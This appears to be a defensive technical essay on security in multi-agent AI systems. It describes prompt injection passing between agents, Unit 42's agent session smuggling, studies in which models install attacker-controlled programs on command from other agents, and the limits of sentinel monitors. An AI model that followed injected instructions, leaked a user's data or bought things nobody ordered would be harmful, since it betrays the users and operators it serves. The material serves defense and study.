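AEGIS also doesn't hide the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. In a streamed reply, these can reveal the length of each token, which lets an observer reconstruct some of the text. A router's operator is well placed to do this because it can collect many examples to learn from through its own accounts with the provider.

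Neither approach costs much time compared with the model itself, which often takes a second or more to reply.

| Design | Median added time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed responses, Guan | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify | Simulated provider on one computer |
| Signed tool calls, Luo and colleagues | 3.0 ms, including encryption | Real router software; the model took a median of 17.8 seconds |
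| AEGIS, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* | 5.7 ms for a small request, 183 ms for 4 MB | Local substitute for the provider; 12 ms more to open a session |

### Harmful messages with valid signatures

A correctly signed message can still contain an attack. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) studied what happens when an agent with a valid login sends another agent a harmful task over A2A. The attacker tries to get the victim to install a small program that connects back to the attacker, who then no longer needs the victim's cooperation. The study combined three agent programs with five language models and produced 1,000 cases.

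Han distinguishes four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops by itself, the agent's software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. A success rate alone would not show which defence had worked. One agent program led to many more refusals than the others, which prompted Han to examine what he calls the *envelope layer*, meaning how content reaches the model and what labels it has, not a signed envelope. When the software labelled content from other agents, tools or memory as untrusted, the models recognised malicious content markedly more often.

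Labels of this kind work well with signatures, because a successful signature check confirms the name in a label such as "from Ana's assistant", which otherwise only repeats what the sender wrote. A model may still ignore the label. Han tuned the attack to produce mixed outcomes, so the study is better evidence that labels help than of how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

### The case for letting gateways read traffic

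Many companies want a gateway to inspect messages for this reason. The gateway can look for customer records, stolen keys and malicious instructions, but only if it can read the traffic. With end-to-end encryption, a compromised agent could send out a customer database through the same channel that protects legitimate bookings, and the gateway could read little more than names and message sizes. The end-to-end argument allows for this kind of control.

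Some attacks are also hard to detect from either end. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a single agent sees only its own part of a conversation and can't detect collusion among the others. They propose *sentinel agents*, which read the traffic and report to a coordinator that can quarantine a suspicious agent. A sentinel in a message's path can block the message, while one that receives copies adds no delay but can raise an alarm only after delivery.

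Gosmar and Dahl tested a sentinel of the second kind on 1,000 artificial messages, half of them attacks. A small language model, Gemma 4 12B, had an F1 score of 0.86 and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless messages, which implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks. Fixed rules alone scored 0.38, and adding them to the model brought no improvement.

In real traffic, attacks would be much rarer. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the sentinel would catch about 8 of the 10 attacks in 10,000 messages and raise about 1,100 false alarms. With that many false alarms, a company couldn't block messages automatically, and a person would struggle to review every alarm. The test also left out collusion, which is the best reason for having a central observer. Still, a larger model would probably do better, and a company that fears a leak may reasonably prefer an imperfect monitor to none.

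#### Signing without encrypting

The objection concerns secrecy, and a signature alone doesn't hide a message's contents. If A signs its messages and leaves them readable, G can inspect and block them but can't change them unnoticed. This seems the best starting point for most business traffic. Signing doesn't suit a gateway that has to remove something, such as a card number, because changing the message breaks the signature. The gateway then has to reject the message or sign its own version, and C has to decide whether to trust the gateway's account of what it removed.

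#### Encrypting selected fields

A could encrypt Ana's passport number for C and leave the dates and price readable, so the gateway can still apply most of its rules. Luo and colleagues' optional encryption similarly hides the body of a request from the router but leaves the model's name visible, because the router needs it to forward the request.

A compromised agent can hide stolen data in the encrypted field, though. The gateway can restrict which agents use such fields and limit the fields' length, but a 100-byte field can still carry a megabyte over 10,000 messages.

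#### Inspecting at the endpoints

Messages are readable before the sender encrypts them and after the receiver decrypts them, so a company can put its monitor next to each agent. Gosmar and Dahl include this arrangement among their designs. Budzyn and colleagues point to AgentSight, a monitoring tool that works inside the Linux kernel and doesn't need the agent's cooperation. It captures what an agent exchanges with its language model, even over encrypted connections, and links this to what the agent then does on the machine.

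Running a monitor on every machine preserves end-to-end encryption, but the company has to install and maintain all of them. Each monitor also sees only one agent, so the monitors have to send their findings to a central place to detect collusion. If they send whole messages, that place becomes as attractive to attackers as the gateway was.

With MLS, a company could instead add a monitor to the group as an ordinary member. The monitor could read everything, but it couldn't forge another member's signature, and the other agents would know it was there. If the group included agents from different companies, somebody would have to decide whose monitor joins. Tagus Travel may well refuse to let B's company read every offer it makes.

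## When the intermediary is itself an agent that rewrites the task

A signature lets C detect whether a gateway changed B's order, but it doesn't protect against B, whose job is to rewrite Ana's request. B signs whatever it writes, so the signature is valid even if the order is wrong.

Suppose B buys Ana's flight from an airline and orders only her room from C, described as "somewhere quiet near the old town". C can ask three questions about the order, and each takes different evidence to answer.

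| Question | What C can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did B send this? | B's signature | What led B to write it |
| Was B entitled to ask? | A token from a login server that C trusts | Whether Ana allowed this particular order |
| Does it say what Ana wanted? | Nothing in B's own message | The whole question |

B's signature answers the first question unless somebody has stolen B's key. A token answers part of the second, because it can show that B may create bookings for Ana, perhaps up to a certain price. That evidence is easily lost when C uses another system to make the booking. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, warns that companies that combine A2A with MCP can create a confused deputy, and that the hard question is whose token reaches the downstream system. If C calls its reservation system with C's own token, that system can't check whether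 B was allowed to request the booking.

The third question is separate from the other two, since B can be genuine and authorised but still mistaken. Honest mistakes also accumulate when each agent works only from its predecessor's version. If every agent kept the meaning intact 98% of the time, a request passed through five agents would arrive intact about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). B's operator may also favour hotels that pay it a commission, or B may have read text that a stranger wrote to mislead it.

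### How prompt injection crosses a hop

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The attacker can type the instructions to the model directly or, in an indirect prompt injection, place them in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, web page, support ticket or tool result (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*). The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them.

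With a single agent, the damage stops at what that agent can do. In a chain it can go further:

1. B collects offers for Ana. One hotel's web page contains a sentence, invisible to human visitors, that asks booking agents to have the guest's past bookings sent to a certain address.
2. B's model takes this for one of the hotel's requirements and adds it to the order. Alternatively, B ignores the sentence but copies the page's text into the order as background.
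3. B signs the order and sends it to C. A2A gives the message the role "user", as it does with every message from a client.
4. C's model reads a request from a business partner with valid credentials. C can open Ana's past bookings, which B can't, and sends them.

The person who wrote the web page has no account with C, and C would have rejected a message from them. But the sentence reaches C from a partner it knows. In the second version of step 2, B handles the text as data, and the text becomes an instruction only when C reads it.

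Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists Agent Cards as another attack route. A client's model reads the skill descriptions on a card to choose an agent, and a description can contain instructions for that model. The client may therefore follow instructions written by a stranger before it sends any task.

### Eighteen models and a command from a colleague

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how 18 models react when a harmful command comes from another agent. They tried three ways to make an agent install a program that would give an attacker control of the computer. In the first, the attacker typed the command to an agent that could run commands. In the second, the attacker hid it in a document that the agent looked up to answer an innocent user's question. In the third, one agent talked to the user and read the poisoned document but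 couldn't run commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

| Route | Models that ran the command at least once |
|---|---|
| Typed by the attacker | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Passed on by another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Whenever an attack succeeded using a command from a document or another agent, the user still got a correct answer to the original question and had no reason to suspect anything.

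Lupinacci and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models trust other agents by default and drop the caution they show towards people. The difference between the document and agent routes comes from three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had also run the command when the attacker typed it, so only Llama 4 refused both a person and a document but obeyed an agent.

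The scoring also doesn't show how often each model complied. The researchers tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the command even once. A model that ran the command in only one try out of ten would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

A third problem is that the second agent's job was to execute whatever the first one sent. It also received the command without the persuasive text that might have made a model suspicious. It might well have obeyed a person who sent the same command. To isolate the effect of trust in other agents, an experimenter would have to keep the job and the message the same and change only the sender's name.

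The result is worrying for C's operator whatever the explanation. C exists to carry out orders that others send, as do many agents. The study also shows how an agent without the means to cause harm can find another agent that has them.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Han (2026) found that labels on outside content make models more careful, which suggests that their obedience to other agents can change. But newer agents are still vulnerable. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant Claude for Chrome and the memory that agents keep between tasks.

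### Agent session smuggling

An agent that receives a task can also send instructions back to the client agent that assigned it. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated this over A2A and named it *agent session smuggling*. A malicious agent accepts an ordinary task, slips extra requests into the conversation while the task is running, and then delivers the result the client wanted.

In both demonstrations, the user's financial assistant asked an attacker-controlled research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, tool list and earlier conversation with the user. This exchange took up 17 lines of its log between the request and the news summary. In the second demonstration, the research assistant presented further steps as part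 of the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 points out that an ordinary chat window would show the user only the summary.

Unit 42 staged both examples, gave no success rate, and had not seen the technique in real attacks. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such attacks. Still, the demonstrations make a good case that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a hostile document, because the agent can adapt its next question to the last answer. Unit 42 does not blame A2A, since the same attack could happen in any protocol where agents remember earlier turns.

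On Ana's trip, C could ask B how much Ana can spend and which other hotels B is considering, then use the answers to raise its price. B can't refuse all questions, because travel companies have ordinary reasons to ask about a budget. Signed Agent Cards don't help, because B already knows it is talking to C. As Unit 42 notes, they prevent impersonation but not the subversion of an agent the client trusts.

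### The October 2026 disclosures

An injected instruction does the most damage when it reaches a tool with a weakness of its own. In October 2026 the independent researcher Anas Mohiuddin Syed described five organisations that had fixed the same kind of flaw after he reported it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

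The flaw is *server-side request forgery*, in which an MCP server accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. The server usually runs inside the company's network, so whoever steers the agent can make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach.

Google's server, which connects agents to databases, cleaned the input it received but followed redirects from one address to another without checking the new destination. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that accepted only approved domains and another that fetched any address. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

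Syed also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, mentions a less serious flaw, with a score of only 2.7, in a server from the security company Rapid7.

All five fixes were in MCP servers, which are tools, and none of the flaws required a second agent to exploit. The flaws are good evidence that a misled agent may have access to a vulnerable tool, but they don't show that anyone has exploited one by sending an instruction through a chain of agents.

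### The dispute over "protocol pivoting"

Syed sees these flaws as part of something larger. His May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), claims to identify a new class of attack, in which the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between protocols to gain abilities that only another protocol offers. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft he submitted to the IETF in June, gives the sequence:

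1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent is processing.
2. The agent uses MCP to call a tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside company under the first one's identity.

The argument for calling this new is that the designers assumed each protocol would operate alone. A company can secure its MCP servers and its A2A connections separately and still overlook what happens when an agent translates between them. The translation loses information. In MCP, B receives the hotel's web page as a tool result, but when B uses that text in an A2A message, nothing marks it as coming from a website.

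The counterargument is that every part is old. Step 1 is ordinary prompt injection, and step 3 is Hardy's confused deputy. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that Google filed its flaw under the standard category for server-side request forgery, and mentions a malicious prompt as just one way to trigger it. In March, speakers at the security conference RSAC had already warned that MCP was bringing back familiar weaknesses, according to IANS's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

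Syed's best argument is his prediction in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. By October, five had. But his critics would have predicted the same, since web developers have been making this mistake for years and developers of MCP servers could be expected to make it too. We also can't calculate a rate from five fixes without knowing how many servers he examined.

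The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument. Step 3 is dangerous because the text loses its origin when an agent rewrites it, and this happens even without a change of protocol, as when B receives a message over A2A and writes a new one over A2A. An attack that succeeds only with two protocols would be evidence for a new class of attack, but the draft describes its four steps without testing them and leaves the subject for further analysis. It also uses the milder term "lateral-movement pattern", after the usual name for an intruder's movement from one system to another.

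The draft states that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, although MCP's authorisation rules include several. A company should still test the whole path from a web page to the last agent's tools, as the draft recommends, because separate tests of each protocol may not cover that path.

### Treating B's message as untrusted data

Antipov concludes that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, and Syed says MCP servers should do the same with everything an agent sends them. This is sound advice, but C can't treat B's message only as data, because the message is a request and C's job is to act on requests. In practice, the rule can only mean that a request gains no extra authority by coming from another agent.

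Websites have long worked this way. A booking form accepts dates from anybody, checks that they are dates and never runs them as commands. C can come close to this by splitting the work. One model reads B's message and fills in a form with dates, room type and price, but has no tools. An ordinary program then checks the form and places the booking. If B's message contains a hidden instruction to send out Ana's past bookings, the form has no field for it. The injected text can still make the model enter a wrong price or date, and it can also get through in a notes field that another model reads later.

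Restricting C to forms makes it less flexible. Companies use agents partly because they can handle requests nobody foresaw, such as a guest asking for a room next to her mother's. The more C restricts itself to forms, the more it resembles the booking websites that agents are meant to improve on.

C could instead ask a model to judge how trustworthy each message is. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built a collection of more than 20,000 messages between agents. Each faulty message had exactly one defect, such as a false statement, a contradiction or irrelevant content. When they asked GPT-4o to rate the messages, its ratings distinguished poorly between sound and faulty messages, and for some defects hardly at all.

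Their own method worked much better. It measures how strongly different parts of a model react to a message, so it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. A current model would probably give better ratings than GPT-4o, which is old. But a message can be true, consistent and relevant and still order something Ana didn't want.

### Sending Ana's signed request to C

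C needs Ana's own words to find out what she wanted. If A and B forward her signed request with their own messages, every agent works from the original, so small errors no longer build up from one version to the next. C can also see when an instruction has nothing to do with the request, such as one to send Ana's past bookings to a stranger when she only asked for a quiet hotel.

Unit 42 proposes a related defence. The client creates a *task anchor* from the user's original request and checks throughout the conversation that the other agent's instructions still fit it. In Unit 42's second demonstration, a purchase of shares clearly doesn't fit a request for news. The questions in the first demonstration are harder to catch, because a research assistant might reasonably ask what the user already owns. Unit 42 gives no test results for the anchor. The anchor also protects only the client that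 holds it, so protecting C would require passing the original request on to C.

Suppose it does, and C compares it with B's order. B has already paid €390 for the flight.

| Ana's request | B's order | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 May | Arrive 12 May, leave 15 May | A simple program |
| At most €600 for flight and hotel | €245 for the room | A simple program that also knows the price of the flight |
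| "Near the old town" | 1.5 km from the castle | A view on what counts as near |
| "Somewhere quiet" | Room facing a courtyard with a restaurant | Knowledge of the hotel and of Ana |
| Nothing about refunds | No refund after booking | A guess at what Ana would accept |

The dates match. The price looks fine to C because €245 is well below €600, but C doesn't see the price of the flight, which brings the trip to €390 + €245 = €635. The next two rows depend on what Ana's words mean. The last row has nothing to compare, but the condition could cost her €245. B had to decide something there because no traveller lists every condition in advance.

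A rule that C should reject every addition would therefore block almost all orders. A rule that permits reasonable additions requires someone or something to decide which ones are reasonable. If a language model decides, B's order may contain text meant to influence its decision.

Before Ana signs, A could reduce the problem by turning her wishes into precise limits, such as a hotel price of at most €210, free cancellation and a distance of no more than 1 km from the castle. Programs could then check nearly everything. A still has to use judgement, but only once, at the start. Ana can correct the limits before they go any further, though she will still leave something out.

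#### Who should make the comparison?

C is not the ideal judge because its company wants to sell the room. If the company knows that Ana would pay up to €600, it has little reason to offer her a lower price. B may also object, because a hotel that receives Ana's name and wishes could deal with her directly next time.

A is better placed because it knows the original request, isn't selling a room and can ask B for the price of the flight. C could hold the order and send back a signed description, as in the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, but with A giving the approval. A would compare the description with Ana's request and add up the prices. This adds a round trip, and A has to read text from C that could contain instructions, so the description should use fixed fields as far as possible. If A approves the order, Ana's original request never has to leave B, but C has to trust A's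 judgement instead of its own.

### Limiting what C can do

C's operator can also prevent some harms by restricting C's tools. If C can create bookings but can't open past ones, a clever message can't make it reveal them. Unlike the other remedies, this one doesn't depend on a person or model interpreting text correctly.

The disclosures show that such limits easily leave gaps. JPMorgan's list of approved domains covered one tool but not the one next to it, and Google's server checked the address it received but not the address it finally reached. Syed therefore recommends checking the destination when the server connects, and also blocking forbidden destinations in the operating system or the container (a sealed-off environment for one program). This block covers every tool on the server, including those whose developers forgot to check.

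A tool can also do more than it appears to. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that even a simple tool for testing network connections may run other commands if it passes on its input without checking it.

Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the problem. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and finds 3.9 times as many on attacks as on defences. About 66% of the papers deal mainly with threats from what agents read, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with threats from what agents do, such as misuse of tools.

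Limits can't stop C from doing its normal job for the wrong reason. C has to be able to book rooms, so it can also book one that Ana didn't want. The operator can cap the damage, for example by refusing orders over €1,000 or more than three bookings for the same guest in a day, but it bases these numbers on its own experience, not on anything from Ana.

### Asking Ana to confirm

Only Ana can say for certain whether a courtyard with a restaurant is quiet enough. Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the request reaches the user through a channel no language model can influence. For Ana, this channel could be a fixed part of the app or a separate notification on her phone.

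The notification should show the flight's price and C's signed description of the order, not B's summary, so that Ana sees €635 next to her €600 limit.

User confirmation works well for a single large step, and it would have stopped the share purchase in Unit 42's second demonstration. In the first demonstration, the financial assistant gave away its information in many small answers, and no sensible app would have asked the user to approve each one.

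Too many questions also defeat the purpose, because if Ana has to approve every search and message, she will start to tap "yes" without reading, or book the trip herself. It makes more sense to ask her only before somebody spends her money, passes on her personal data or does something she can't undo. C can remove one of those occasions by holding the room free for a few hours, so a wrong order costs nothing until she answers.
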